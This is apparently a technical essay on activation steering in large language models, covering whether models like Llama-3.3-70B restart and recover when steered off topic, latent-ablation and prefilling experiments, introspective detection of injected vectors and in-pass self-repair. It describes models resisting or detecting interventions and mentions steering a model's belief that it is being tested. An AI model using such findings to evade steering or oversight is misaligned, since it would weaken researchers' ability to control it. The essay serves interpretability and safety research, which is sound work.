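An answer that drifts back to the question without saying so doesn't count as a recovery. McKenzie and colleagues tried to capture these cases with a second grading prompt, which asked a model to rate from 0 to 10 how far an answer shifted from off-topic to on-topic. A person then rated 40 of the answers without seeing the model's ratings, and gave an average of only 3.3 to those the model had rated 8 or higher. Some of these answers had never gone off topic, some were entirely in another language, and others stayed mildly off topic throughout. The researchers therefore left this measure out of their quantitative results, and how often models recover without saying so remains unknown.

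The calibration also hides silent correction. If a model silently cancelled half of every push, its answers would stay on topic at strengths that derail other models, so the calibration would raise its steering strength until its first attempts also averaged 30. Its ESR rate would then not measure the half it had cancelled. To find such gradual correction, an experimenter would have to compare the models' calibrated strengths, adjusted for the length of each model's residual stream, and any difference could still have causes other than feedback.

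The choice of steering layer makes the comparison between models less reliable. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80 because they saw clearer recovery there, although its SAE came from layer 50. They acknowledge that choosing a layer for its favourable results could introduce bias. For Gemma-2-27B, they tried two layers and kept the one with more recovery. They steered the three smallest models about 60% of the way through their layers.

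Steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers to process the change and perhaps counteract it, as the experimenters suggest. Llama-3.3-70B had 47 layers above the steered one, and Llama-3.1-8B had 13. The difference in their recovery could therefore reflect the choice of layer as well as model size, and the two models may also differ in training.

To prevent the loops that strong steering can cause, the experimenters applied a repetition penalty during generation, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. The penalty could also help to end a digression about body positions, because it makes the obvious words for them less likely once the model has used them. That would be feedback through the text, but it would come from the sampling program rather than the model. The penalty might contribute to the recovery rates, but it can't easily explain why Llama-3.3-70B recovered more than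 the others, since all five models had the same penalty.

### Evidence from newer models

Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2 both date from 2024, and there is no known direct replication on a model from 2025 or 2026. Several of the experimenters work at AE Studio, which says in *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast* that a grant from the UK AI Security Institute is now funding a continuation.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports the closest test on a newer model family, an attempt to steer Gemma 3 models towards wrong answers to factual questions. The range of steering strengths that worked was narrower in larger models. This agrees with the pattern in McKenzie and colleagues' results, but it doesn't identify feedback as the cause, because a large model might resist a wrong answer before it generates any text.

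Newer models don't resist all constant steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B and the more recent Qwen3.6-27B malicious system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question) and steered the models back towards honesty. Steering every token worked in both. An honest answer still addresses the user's question, so a loop that corrects only digressions would not counteract this steering. If the setpoint were instead everything in the prompt, including the malicious instructions, the models should have pulled the answers back towards dishonesty.

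### Comparison with the three kinds of loop

The visible recoveries look most like threshold correction. In the probability example, the text goes through two absurd methods with no sign of correction, then changes course in one sentence. The self-monitoring instruction makes such changes more frequent without altering first attempts, as a lower threshold would. However, the evidence favours a threshold partly because the grader counts only abrupt restarts.

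The simplest threshold loop fits poorly in one respect, because it predicts repeated resets while the steering continues, whereas the second attempt about probability stayed mostly on topic. This behaviour is closer to a switch with two stable positions, in which a restart moves the text from off topic to on topic and the new on-topic text then helps keep it there. McKenzie and colleagues find that recent on-topic text helps, but they conclude that ordinary continuation of the text doesn't fully explain the recovery. When a restart brought no improvement, the steering may have pulled the text off topic again, or the answer may never have properly returned to the question.

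Proportional correction predicts a lasting error that grows with steering strength. The score of 75, compared with about 90 for unsteered answers, is consistent with a lasting error, but a threshold loop or an integral loop with a distorted sensor could also produce it. The strength sweep doesn't show whether the error grows, because it measures how often the model recovers, not how far off topic recovered answers remain. First attempts tend to be either largely on topic or completely derailed, which is some evidence against a purely proportional loop, since that should leave many answers in between.

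These results give no evidence of integral action. Each attempt has a single score, so the scores can't show whether an error shrinks as the answer goes on, and the Snell's law example suggests that some error can survive a successful restart. McKenzie and colleagues also never stopped the steering partway through an answer. In their closest experiment, they moved the steered text into a fresh, unsteered run. This removed the steering but also replaced the stored keys and values, which might have held a built-up correction.

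## How much of the recovery depends on the generated text

Llama-3.3-70B could detect a digression in two ways. When it writes about standing and sitting positions in answer to a question about probability, it takes those words back in as input and could detect that they don't fit. Its later layers could also detect that the added vector is abnormal, even while the text still reads well. Only the first is feedback through generated text. The second resembles what engineers call feedforward control, as when a thermostat senses a fan heater directly and turns the radiator down before the room warms up.

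Whether the model is reacting to the steering itself or to the text it has generated, the reaction appears in its internal activity, because the model processes text there too. An internal signal just before a restart therefore doesn't show which of the two caused it. To find out, an experimenter has to give the model the same text without steering it, or steer it without that text.

### Restarts in an unsteered model

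McKenzie and colleagues did the first of these in a prefilling control. They kept the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers that Llama-3.3-70B had written under steering. Then they gave each opening to the same model as the start of its own answer and let it continue without steering. The model restarted in 7.0% of 200 runs with 500-character openings. The rates were 13.5%, 11.3% and 11.9% with openings of 1,100, 1,500 and 2,000 characters. About 95% of these restarts improved the answer.

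Off-topic words alone can therefore cause a restart. The steering vector was no longer applied, and the model had recomputed the keys and values from the words, so they held no trace of the vector.

For comparison, the experimenters used answers to the same prompts with steering throughout and no prefilled opening. Only 2–3% of these contained a restart, and about half of the restarts improved the answer. The rate is lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment because the experimenters chose prompts that gave off-topic answers long enough to cut. This favoured cases in which the steered model doesn't recover, since an answer that corrects itself early has no long off-topic stretch. They didn't keep the steered counts for each opening length, so only the overall range is available.

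The two groups also differ in that every prefilled run began off topic, whereas some of the steered answers may have stayed on topic throughout and so had nothing to correct. But even if a third of the steered answers stayed on topic, the restart rate among the rest would be at most 4.5%, still below every prefilled rate.

Restarts are rarer with steering than without it, so if the push itself helps to alert the model, that effect must be small or outweighed by something that suppresses restarts. One likely reason restarts are rarer is that the push favours words about the steered topic at the point where the model would have to write "wait". The push may also distort the comparison between the text and the question.

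The stored keys and values might also suppress restarts by making the digression look intended. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports a related effect in Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind and forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the model's activations on the sentence, before the forced reply, the model called the word an accident less often and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. Injecting the vector only after the reply did not have a similar effect.

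In a steered answer, too, each off-topic word follows activity that already contains the topic. The prefilling control removes that activity, which could make the same words look more like a mistake than they did when the model wrote them. The prefilled rates may therefore overstate how often those words would cause a restart in an ordinary steered answer.

The rates are also weak evidence that the model averages its recent text rather than adding up its errors. If it added them up, longer digressions should cause more restarts, but the rate levels off after 1,100 characters. However, the longer openings came from fewer answers, the ones in which the steered model had gone longest without correcting itself.

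The difference in success is easier to interpret. Without steering, Llama-3.3-70B almost always succeeds on a second attempt, so it can usually answer these questions once it has started over. In the training experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, more restarts did not lead to better corrections. The success of unsteered second attempts supports one of the two explanations for that result, that continued steering may limit how good a second attempt can be.

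Even without steering, about nine in ten prefilled runs contained no restart, so the off-topic text does not reliably trigger explicit correction. Some of these runs may have returned to the question without announcing it, which the grader doesn't count.

### Staying on topic after a restart

Steering continues after a restart, yet the model often stays on topic. The simplest explanation is that on-topic words make more on-topic words likely. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B had restarted and improved. They gave the steered model an on-topic opening of matched length and scored what it wrote next under the same steering.

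| Condition, with steering on throughout | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No opening supplied | 8.7 |
| Matched on-topic opening | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The matched opening raised the score about 22 points above the baseline, and the model's own recovery raised it about 46 points. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. They treat the other half as sustained resistance to the steering, which they consider more important to explain than the restart itself.

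But the selection of episodes inflates the third score, 54.5. It includes only episodes whose last attempt scored higher than the first, so it leaves out every restart that failed. The 30.4 score includes both good and bad continuations.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the main experiment, 51% of restarts improved the answer. Suppose that the same share applies here, and that failed restarts scored 8.7, like the steered answers with no opening. The average over all restarts would then be

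0.51 × 54.5 + 0.49 × 8.7 ≈ 32

which is barely above 30.4. If failed restarts scored 20, the average would be about 38, leaving 7 of the original 24 points. The gap would survive better if many failed restarts had interrupted answers that were already good, because their scores would then be higher. The reported significance level (p < 0.001) doesn't address this problem, since a significance test can't correct for the selection of the episodes. A fairer comparison would include every restart, whether or not it helped.

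Even a real gap could come from the text itself, because a natural recovery contains more than on-topic words. In the probability example, the model wrote that its earlier methods "are not real", apologised and announced some actual ways to calculate probability. A language model is likely to continue such a passage with a serious answer, because that is what usually follows an apology of this kind. A matched opening of the same length lacks the rejected digression and the promise to do better. The experiment therefore shows, at most, that *recent on-topic text* doesn't explain the whole recovery. The rest could come from other features of the text, from the stored keys and values, or from later layers that counteract the vector directly.

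### Removing 26 latents

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that contribute to restarts. They had Llama-3.3-70B answer the 38 original requests without steering, then shuffled the answers so that each followed the wrong request. Using a search tool from Goodfire, the company that trained the SAE, they found 26 latents whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. They then steered the model as before while holding these latents at zero.

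| Condition | Answers | Answers with a restart | ESR rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests, no latents removed | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Original requests, all 26 removed | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Original requests, random latents removed | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| New requests, no latents removed | 239 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| New requests, all 26 removed | 238 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| New requests, only the 18 more active off topic removed | 239 | 5.4% | 3.3% |
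| New requests, only the 8 more active on topic removed | 240 | 4.6% | 2.9% |

On the original requests, removing the latents cut restarts by a quarter, from roughly 360 to 270, a drop too large to be explained by chance. First attempts scored about the same (26.3 before removal and 27.4 after), and about half of the restarts still improved the answer. The latents seem to affect whether the model starts over, but not how well it does after restarting.

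The random control used three sets of 26 latents that were active about as often and as strongly as the original 26. Removing them didn't reduce restarts, so the effect isn't a general result of disabling active latents. But three quarters of the restarts remained after the original 26 were removed, so most of the mechanism must be outside those latents or have a backup.

McKenzie and colleagues had found the latents with the same 38 requests they used to measure the effect, so they used new requests to check for overfitting. The new results were in the same direction but much weaker. The paper reports that the ESR rate fell by 30–45% for all three removals, but its own figures for the full set show a fall of 24%, from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from about 12 recoveries to 9.

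The last two rows are the hardest to explain with a simple detector, in which some latents become active when the text strays from the question and enough activity triggers a restart. Removing the 18 latents that were more active on mismatched answers reduced restarts by about half, and so did removing the 8 that were more active on matched answers. Removing all 26 did no more than either removal alone. With a simple detector, removing the 18 should have disabled it, and removing the 8 should have had little effect.

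McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the 8 latents may inhibit or gate other parts of the mechanism. The latents may also help to write the correction. Some have automatic labels about realising a mistake or needing to correct something, so removing them could make a phrase like "I made a mistake" less likely even if the model had registered the error. In control terms, they would then be part of the means of correction rather than the sensor. However, the labels are unreliable, and the two removals left only 13 and 11 restarts, so the similarity between the two results could be luck.

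The timing of the activity doesn't establish a link to recovery either. In 146 successful recoveries, the 26 latents were on average 4.4 times as active during the digression as in ordinary answers, and their activity began to fall before the restart. A separate group of latents, with labels about apologies and mistakes, became more active as the restart approached. But the ordinary answers were correct from the start. To link the activity to recovery, the experimenters would also need to compare digressions that never ended in a restart. Without that comparison, the 4.4-fold difference shows only that the latents respond to off-topic answers, which is the criterion the search used to choose them.

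After the restart, the 26 latents were still about twice as active as in ordinary answers. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the steering still influences the model and that the model may have to suppress it. But the abandoned digression remains in the context and could also keep the latents more active.

The search for latents used unsteered answers placed after the wrong request, so the latents it found respond to a mismatch between question and text, regardless of who wrote the text. They could well be part of how the model processes its own off-topic text, but they aren't evidence that it detects the steering vector.

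McKenzie and colleagues have narrowed their claims accordingly. In the first version of the paper, they called the latents off-topic detectors and described the ablation as "causal evidence for dedicated self-monitoring circuits". In the July 2026 version, they renamed the latents "self-correction-associated" after comments from reviewers, and they claim only that removing the set reduces explicit self-correction. They now describe the restart as largely a response to the text. In their summary for general readers, they also attribute the visible restart, in many cases, to the model reading its own off-topic text. Their project page still has the heading "We found circuits that drive the behavior", although the narrower claim fits the results much better.

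### Detecting a vector without off-topic text

Internal detection is still possible, and there is some evidence for it in the same model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated their experiment with altered keys and values on Llama-3.3-70B. The words were identical with and without the injection, so they gave no clue about whether a thought had been injected. When asked whether it detected an injected thought, the model answered with 75.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

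This result did not hold when the researchers added the explanatory document that had helped the Qwen model. Accuracy fell to 37.9%, and the Llama model answered "yes" in 97% of the trials without an injection.

A tendency to say "yes" is a general problem for such experiments. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers about injected thoughts with its answers to factual questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, a general shift towards "yes" explained all of the model's apparent ability to detect the injection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) lists the same shift as a known confound. Such a shift can't easily explain the results from Claude Opus 4.1, since Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost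 no shift in their Qwen model's answers to factual questions with clear answers, though its answers to questions that commonly mislead people did shift.

A model can also detect that something is unusual without being able to identify the source. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell steered trials from normal ones at better than chance. When the researchers added trials with altered input text instead of steering, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The models' success at detecting steering may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that detecting an irregularity can still count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it.

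For a feedback loop, what a mechanism does matters more than what it is called. A general sense that something is off could respond to both strange words and a strange residual stream, in which case the two routes would share a detection mechanism. The model also would not need to know what was wrong. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts and found that models can detect an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept. That would be too little information to subtract the right vector, but it might be enough for a restart, because the question is still in the prompt.

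Models may not use this ability when nobody asks them to. Lindsey usually tells the model that someone may inject a thought. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. The requests in the recovery experiment don't include even that question. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection is strongest when a model answers as the assistant it was trained to be, and they attribute the ability largely to training after the initial learning from text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that the same work traced detection in Gemma3-27B to features that switch off a default "no". A signal could therefore be present in the model without reaching the output.

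*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gives a clearer case of a state that affects a model without the model reporting it. The study injected a "pain" state that changed the model's behaviour and could still be read from its activity. The model reported the state more often than in matched controls in only one test, by 2.2 percentage points.

One of Lindsey's examples looks much like the recoveries under steering. With a vector for "amphitheaters" injected at a late layer, Claude Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything. It then wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, followed by "wait, that's odd" and a correct report of the injection. Lindsey doesn't count such cases as introspection, because the model could have inferred the injection from its own output. For the same reason, they are good examples of feedback through text, though the prompt had told the model to look for an injection.

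So the internal route is possible in Llama-3.3-70B, but the evidence that it causes restarts is much weaker than the evidence that the generated text does. The self-monitoring results are weak evidence for the same conclusion, since the instruction about going off-topic worked better than the one that named the steered latent. However, the two instructions also give the model different tasks.

### Separating the words from the stored keys and values

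The prefilling control removed the push and the steered keys and values together. An experimenter could separate their effects by combining the two methods already in use. The experimenter would stop a steered answer at a fixed length and keep its words, then either keep its keys and values or recompute them from the same words without steering. The model would then continue each version with the push on or off. Processing on-topic answers with and without steering would show whether the vector can cause a restart when the text contains no mistake.

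| Words so far | Keys and values | Push from here on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic | Steered | On | The ordinary steered answer |
| Off topic | Steered | Off | Effect of the stored trace alone |
| Off topic | Clean | On | Effect of the continuing push alone |
| Off topic | Clean | Off | The existing prefilling control |
| On topic | Steered | On | Internal detection without a visible error |
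| On topic | Clean | Off | Rate of needless restarts |

If recovery depends mainly on the generated text, restarts should depend mainly on whether that text is off topic. If the keys and values stored under steering make a digression look intended, clean keys and values should produce more restarts than steered ones for the same text. If the model restarts more often in on-topic text under steering than in the last row, that would be the best evidence for internal detection.

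In the second row, the steering stops but the stored keys and values remain. If the model had built up a correction in them, that correction would briefly push the text away from the steered topic.

The experimenter should include every steered answer that reaches the chosen length off topic, whether or not it later recovered, and score all the continuations. About 190 answers per condition would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a restart rate of 3% from one of 10%, though smaller differences would need far more answers. In the third row, each new token written under steering adds steered keys and values to the clean ones, so the experimenter should compare only the first few sentences of those continuations.

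## Other reasons a push can fail, and cases where the loop amplifies it

A steered model may stay on topic for reasons that have nothing to do with the words it has written, because its later layers can weaken a push before it writes anything. In the scalar example, suppose these layers cancel a share r of the push. The text then settles at

x* = 0.1(1 − r)d / (0.1 + k)

With d = 1, x settles at 0.25 if the layers cancel three quarters of the push and the text corrects nothing (r = 0.75, k = 0). It also settles at 0.25 if the layers cancel nothing and the text corrects with k = 0.3. We therefore can't tell from the final level which one is happening.

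### Repair within a single pass

Researchers discovered this kind of repair by removing parts of models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then measured the score of the model's original top answer. A later attention layer often added more to that answer's score than it had before the replacement. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. This happens while the model computes a single token, so it doesn't involve feedback through generated text.

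Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, and found the same effect across several model families and on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average, varied widely between tokens and sometimes overshot. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from rescaling alone. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so when the model rescales the stream to a standard size, everything that remains becomes larger.

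Removing a component tests only one level of disturbance. It can't show whether other components switch on when they detect a loss or respond all the time. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the level. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They then set these neurons to a dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is neutral and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component r to the verdict followed a straight line:

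E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the part that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ_r is a fixed slope. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope opposes the main neurons even in an undisturbed model. When an experimenter removes the main signal, this opposition disappears too, which looks like repair.

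This is proportional action with a fixed gain and no memory, so it should remove only a constant fraction of a push. The response is linear only for doses between −1 and 1, and levels off beyond that range.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to steering, because they amplified a layer's output as well as reducing it. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. As they scaled a layer's output from zero to double its normal size, the next layer's opposition grew almost linearly. Beyond double, it began to weaken.

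They suggest that steering may need strengths up to ten times a feature's highest natural value to overcome this correction, but they didn't test steering vectors. They also found that the next layer reverses some directions almost completely and amplifies others by about half, so the amount of correction could depend heavily on the vector.

Later layers don't seem to erase a steering vector completely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a 2025 study of vectors trained to improve reasoning, measured the alignment of the shifts that a vector causes as they pass through the model. The cosine similarity was at least 0.8 one layer later, stayed above 0.3 throughout, and rose towards the end. But cosine similarity compares only directions, so the layers may still have made the shift smaller.

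If repair levels off under a strong push, repair could narrow the range of usable strengths even without text feedback. The experimenter would need a stronger push to see any effect, but the text might become incoherent at the same strength as it would without repair.

### Whether larger models are harder to steer

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards or away from refusing harmful requests. Each model chose between two lettered answers, one a refusal and the other an offer to help. The largest effect that steering had on this choice fell with model size, and they fitted the curve

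y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest, so nearly all of the fall comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The fit is also weak evidence for an exponential law, because a curve with three adjustable constants can match almost any three falling values.

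Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the steering vector with more computation in later layers. Feedback through text can't be the cause, because they measured the choice of a single letter.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found the opposite trend in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Steering raised the probability of a target word by 0.011 on average in the smallest model and by 0.037 in the largest. The number of concepts that responded rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, then levelled off between the two largest models. These models are all smaller than the ones in the Llama 2 study, so steering might become easier with size at first and harder later. The two studies also used different tasks and model families.

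### The Gemma 3 test

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* tested steering on Gemma 3 models of several sizes with the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" The correct answer is a falcon. Claude built a steering vector from the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about caracaras. The experiment added this vector at a range of strengths and recorded, for each one, how often the answers contained "owl" and how well the steered model did on five simple Python questions. The usable range consists of the strengths at which a model gives the wrong answer but can still write code.

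The largest models had no usable range because they became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author also tried a geography question and a question about planets on the three smallest models, and the range again narrowed as model size increased.

The post presents this as a possible sign that steering will soon fail, and mentions recovery in Llama-3.3-70B as related evidence. In the comments, however, the author favours a different explanation for most of the effect. Larger models may recall facts through circuits that span more layers and have more redundancy, which makes them hard to override with one vector. The author also suspects that specific false facts are unusually hard to steer towards.

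Commenters objected that the test used the simplest form of steering. In a larger model, a straight push may more easily produce activations unlike any that occur naturally, so better vectors might still work. One commenter recommended steering more layers and asking more varied questions. That commenter had tested a weight-based method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear limit.

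Another commenter attributed resistance to self-repair and linked self-repair to dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

A push can also fail because it is applied at the wrong layer. Billa found that vectors for facts had almost no effect in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and worked only in late layers. A fair comparison of model sizes would need a separate search for the best layer in each model.

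Even a flawless version of the test would provide little evidence about text feedback. After writing "A caracara is a", a model has no mistake in its text to react to, and the next word decides the result. If the model wrote "owl" and then corrected itself, the answer would still contain "owl" and count as successful steering. So later correction can't explain why the larger models never gave the wrong answer. The author chose false facts as a stand-in for steering a model's belief that it is being tested, and that belief could affect a much longer text.

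### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

Text can also amplify a push. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers inserted errors into a model's record of its own earlier answers during a long task. The model's accuracy at turn 100 fell as they inserted more errors. This also happened with larger models, but not with Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

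*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice questions after showing them wrong answers. More than 75% of the models' mistakes repeated a wrong answer from the context. A model choosing at random among three wrong options would match a given one only a third of the time. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even a wrong one.

Recognising an error doesn't always prevent this. *Contextual Drag* (2026) examined cases in which a model had correctly judged an earlier draft to be wrong. In Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the faulty draft still generally influenced the structure of the next attempt. Nemotron models recovered some of their accuracy and sometimes did better than they had without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained much less accurate. In control terms, GPT-OSS-20B detected the error but failed to correct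 for it.

None of these studies used steering, and their errors were mostly plausible wrong answers. In the prefilling control with Llama-3.3-70B, where the errors were obvious digressions, some runs restarted. The same model might therefore correct obvious errors but build on subtle ones. If so, text feedback would help an experimenter who steers towards a slightly different tone or opinion, because the steered text would look reasonable.

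An example from Zhu and Zhu fits this. They steered only the last token of a prompt that asked how to synthesise a drug. The model began its answer with "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering. Continuing to refuse is consistent with an opening apology, so the generated text does not push the model to reverse its refusal. The altered keys and values could also have helped sustain the refusal.

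### Collapse into repetition

Amplification could also damage the text itself. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* examines how steering breaks Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using vectors made from the difference between contrasting examples. The study covers seven behaviours and describes two kinds of failure: repetition collapse, where the model repeats itself, and truncation collapse, where the answer breaks off. Collapse could set in abruptly, and the risk depended on the behaviour and on whether the steering was towards it or away from it.

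Repetition could well involve feedback, since each repeated phrase makes another more likely, but a single misplaced end marker can cut an answer short without any feedback. The researchers also found that steering only the early tokens reduced collapse while still changing the behaviour. The continuing push therefore seems to matter as well, because if the text alone could sustain a collapse, a short push might have been enough to start one.

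One can test whether damage compounds by varying the share of tokens that receive the push. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) varied this share while steering Gemma 2 2B away from toxic language, and measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable and usually less fluent.

| Share of tokens steered, chosen at random | Perplexity | Rise in log perplexity |
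|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| 20% | 25.6 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 0.55 |
| All | 41.2 | 0.58 |

Eshraghi and colleagues write that the displacement accumulates across the sequence. But log perplexity, roughly the average surprise per token, rises about in proportion to the share of steered tokens, as one would expect if each steered token did damage independently. Runaway amplification should produce a steeper rise at high shares. However, the researchers also limited the size of the activations and penalised repetition, both of which could have prevented runaway amplification.

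The strengths used in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also suggest that damage doesn't always build up quickly. The maximum strength was 50 in a Gemma model and 80 in a Llama model, whether the researchers steered every generated token or only the last prompt token. When they steered the whole prompt as well as the answer, the maximum was 3 in both models. Usable ranges are therefore comparable only between experiments that steer the same tokens.

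### Feeding back an average instead of a word

A feedback loop can become unstable even when each step works normally. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a loop in which the model never chooses a word. The next input is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

next input = Σ p_i e_i

Here p_i is the probability of token i and e_i is its vector. If the model gives "is" a probability of 60% and "it" 40%, the next input is a 60–40 mixture of their vectors.

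Jones ran this loop in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, adding a constant steering vector. The loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, depending on the steering strength and the temperature, which controls how even the next-token probabilities are. In a chaotic loop, tiny differences between two runs grow exponentially until the runs have nothing in common. Such a change in behaviour as a setting varies is called a bifurcation.

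In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Jones mapped steering strengths between about 6% and 8% of the residual stream's typical length. In this range, about 30% of the combinations of strength and temperature were chaotic, and they lay next to combinations that produced repeating text. Steering contributed to the chaos mainly by changing which tokens competed. When two tokens are nearly tied, a slight change in the input moves a lot of probability from one to the other, which changes the next mixture, and so on.

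Ordinary generation differs because the program picks a single word at each step. A slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the text the same, although the stored keys and values may still differ slightly. Occasionally the change leads the program to pick a different word, and the two texts diverge abruptly.

The context also grows during ordinary generation. Jones's loop has a fixed prompt followed by one changing input, so the model has no earlier text against which to detect a digression. Jones therefore treats ordinary generation as a different system. The results show that a small change in a constant push can abruptly destabilise a language model's feedback loop, but they can't explain the collapses in Llama 3.1.

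### Steering and drift over long text

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) offers the most direct measurement of whether steering fades. Vitenko steered Qwen3-1.7B at every paragraph break to stop it from doubting its own reasoning, then counted paragraphs that began with words like "Wait" or "Hmm". Steering cut their share from 41.8% to 0.4% among the 6th to 10th paragraphs, and from 46.8% to zero among the 31st to 50th. A random vector of the same length had little effect, leaving the share in the later group at 43.1%.

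The effect was immediate and did not fade. But the added vector had the same norm as the residual stream and removed nearly all expressions of doubt, so the text could have weakened the push considerably without changing the count. The vector also suppressed the words a model would use to announce a correction. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether a model corrects visible mistakes.

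To test how much of the effect the stored keys and values carry, Vitenko also ran the same 789 finished answers through the model with and without steering. Right after a steered paragraph break, the probability of the actual next token typically differed by a factor of several hundred between the two runs. For all other tokens, the typical ratio was 1.00, and 99.1% of ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2, so most of any lasting effect must have come through the words. But only about 1% of tokens came right after a steered break, and steering every token could have a much larger effect through the keys and values.

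Evidence from long conversations without steering is mixed. Dongre and colleagues report that drift levelled off both in their rewriting task and in τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated users, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, accuracy kept falling as errors accumulated. One possible reason is that all the answers in that task had the same form, which made earlier mistakes an easy pattern to copy.

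### Telling repair, correction and amplification apart

An experimenter could separate the three effects by measuring the push before the model writes anything, then measuring how long a digression lasts. The table shows what the scalar example predicts for a push of d = 1. The last column compares two texts under the same push, one that starts off topic and one that starts on topic. It gives the share of the gap between them that remains after ten steps.

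| | Off topic after one step | Final level | Gap left after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair or text feedback | 0.1 | 1 | 35% |
| Repair within a pass (r = 0.75) | 0.025 | 0.25 | 35% |
| Correction through text (k = 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.25 | Under 1% |
| Amplification through text (k = −0.05) | 0.1 | 2 | 60% |

To measure repair, an experimenter would add the vector while the model computes its first token and record how much this raises the probability of words about the steered topic. They would then repeat the measurement with the outputs of all later layers held at their unsteered values. If the vector has less effect when the later layers are not held fixed, those layers are repairing the change. Later layers also help turn a concept into suitable words, so this comparison measures their net effect and could hide some repair.

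To measure text feedback, the experimenter would give the steered model an off-topic opening and an on-topic opening of the same length, processing both with steering on so that both have steered keys and values. They would then score each sentence the model writes next and track the gap between the scores after the two openings. As a baseline, they would repeat the comparison with a request to write about anything at all, where changing the subject isn't a mistake. The model is correcting its text if the gap closes faster with a specific question than with the open request, while the text is amplifying the push if the gap closes more slowly or widens.

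The experimenter should plot individual answers as well as averages, because a few abrupt restarts can look like a small, steady correction in the average. The test should include both subtle errors and obvious digressions, because a model might correct one kind and amplify the other.

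## Constant vectors and controllers computed in advance

Steering with a constant vector can't adjust to repair, correction or amplification, because the rule h′ = h + αv includes no measurement. It adds the same αv at a token that already expresses the concept strongly as at one that doesn't express it at all.

Directional ablation is also a fixed rule, but its effect depends on the model's state. It weakens a concept by subtracting the part of the residual stream that lies along the concept's direction:

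h′ = h − (v·h)v

Here v has length one, and the projection v·h measures how far h points along v. Suppose three tokens have projections of 3, 0.5 and −2. Ablation sets all three to 0, whereas adding −3v changes them to 0, −2.5 and −5.

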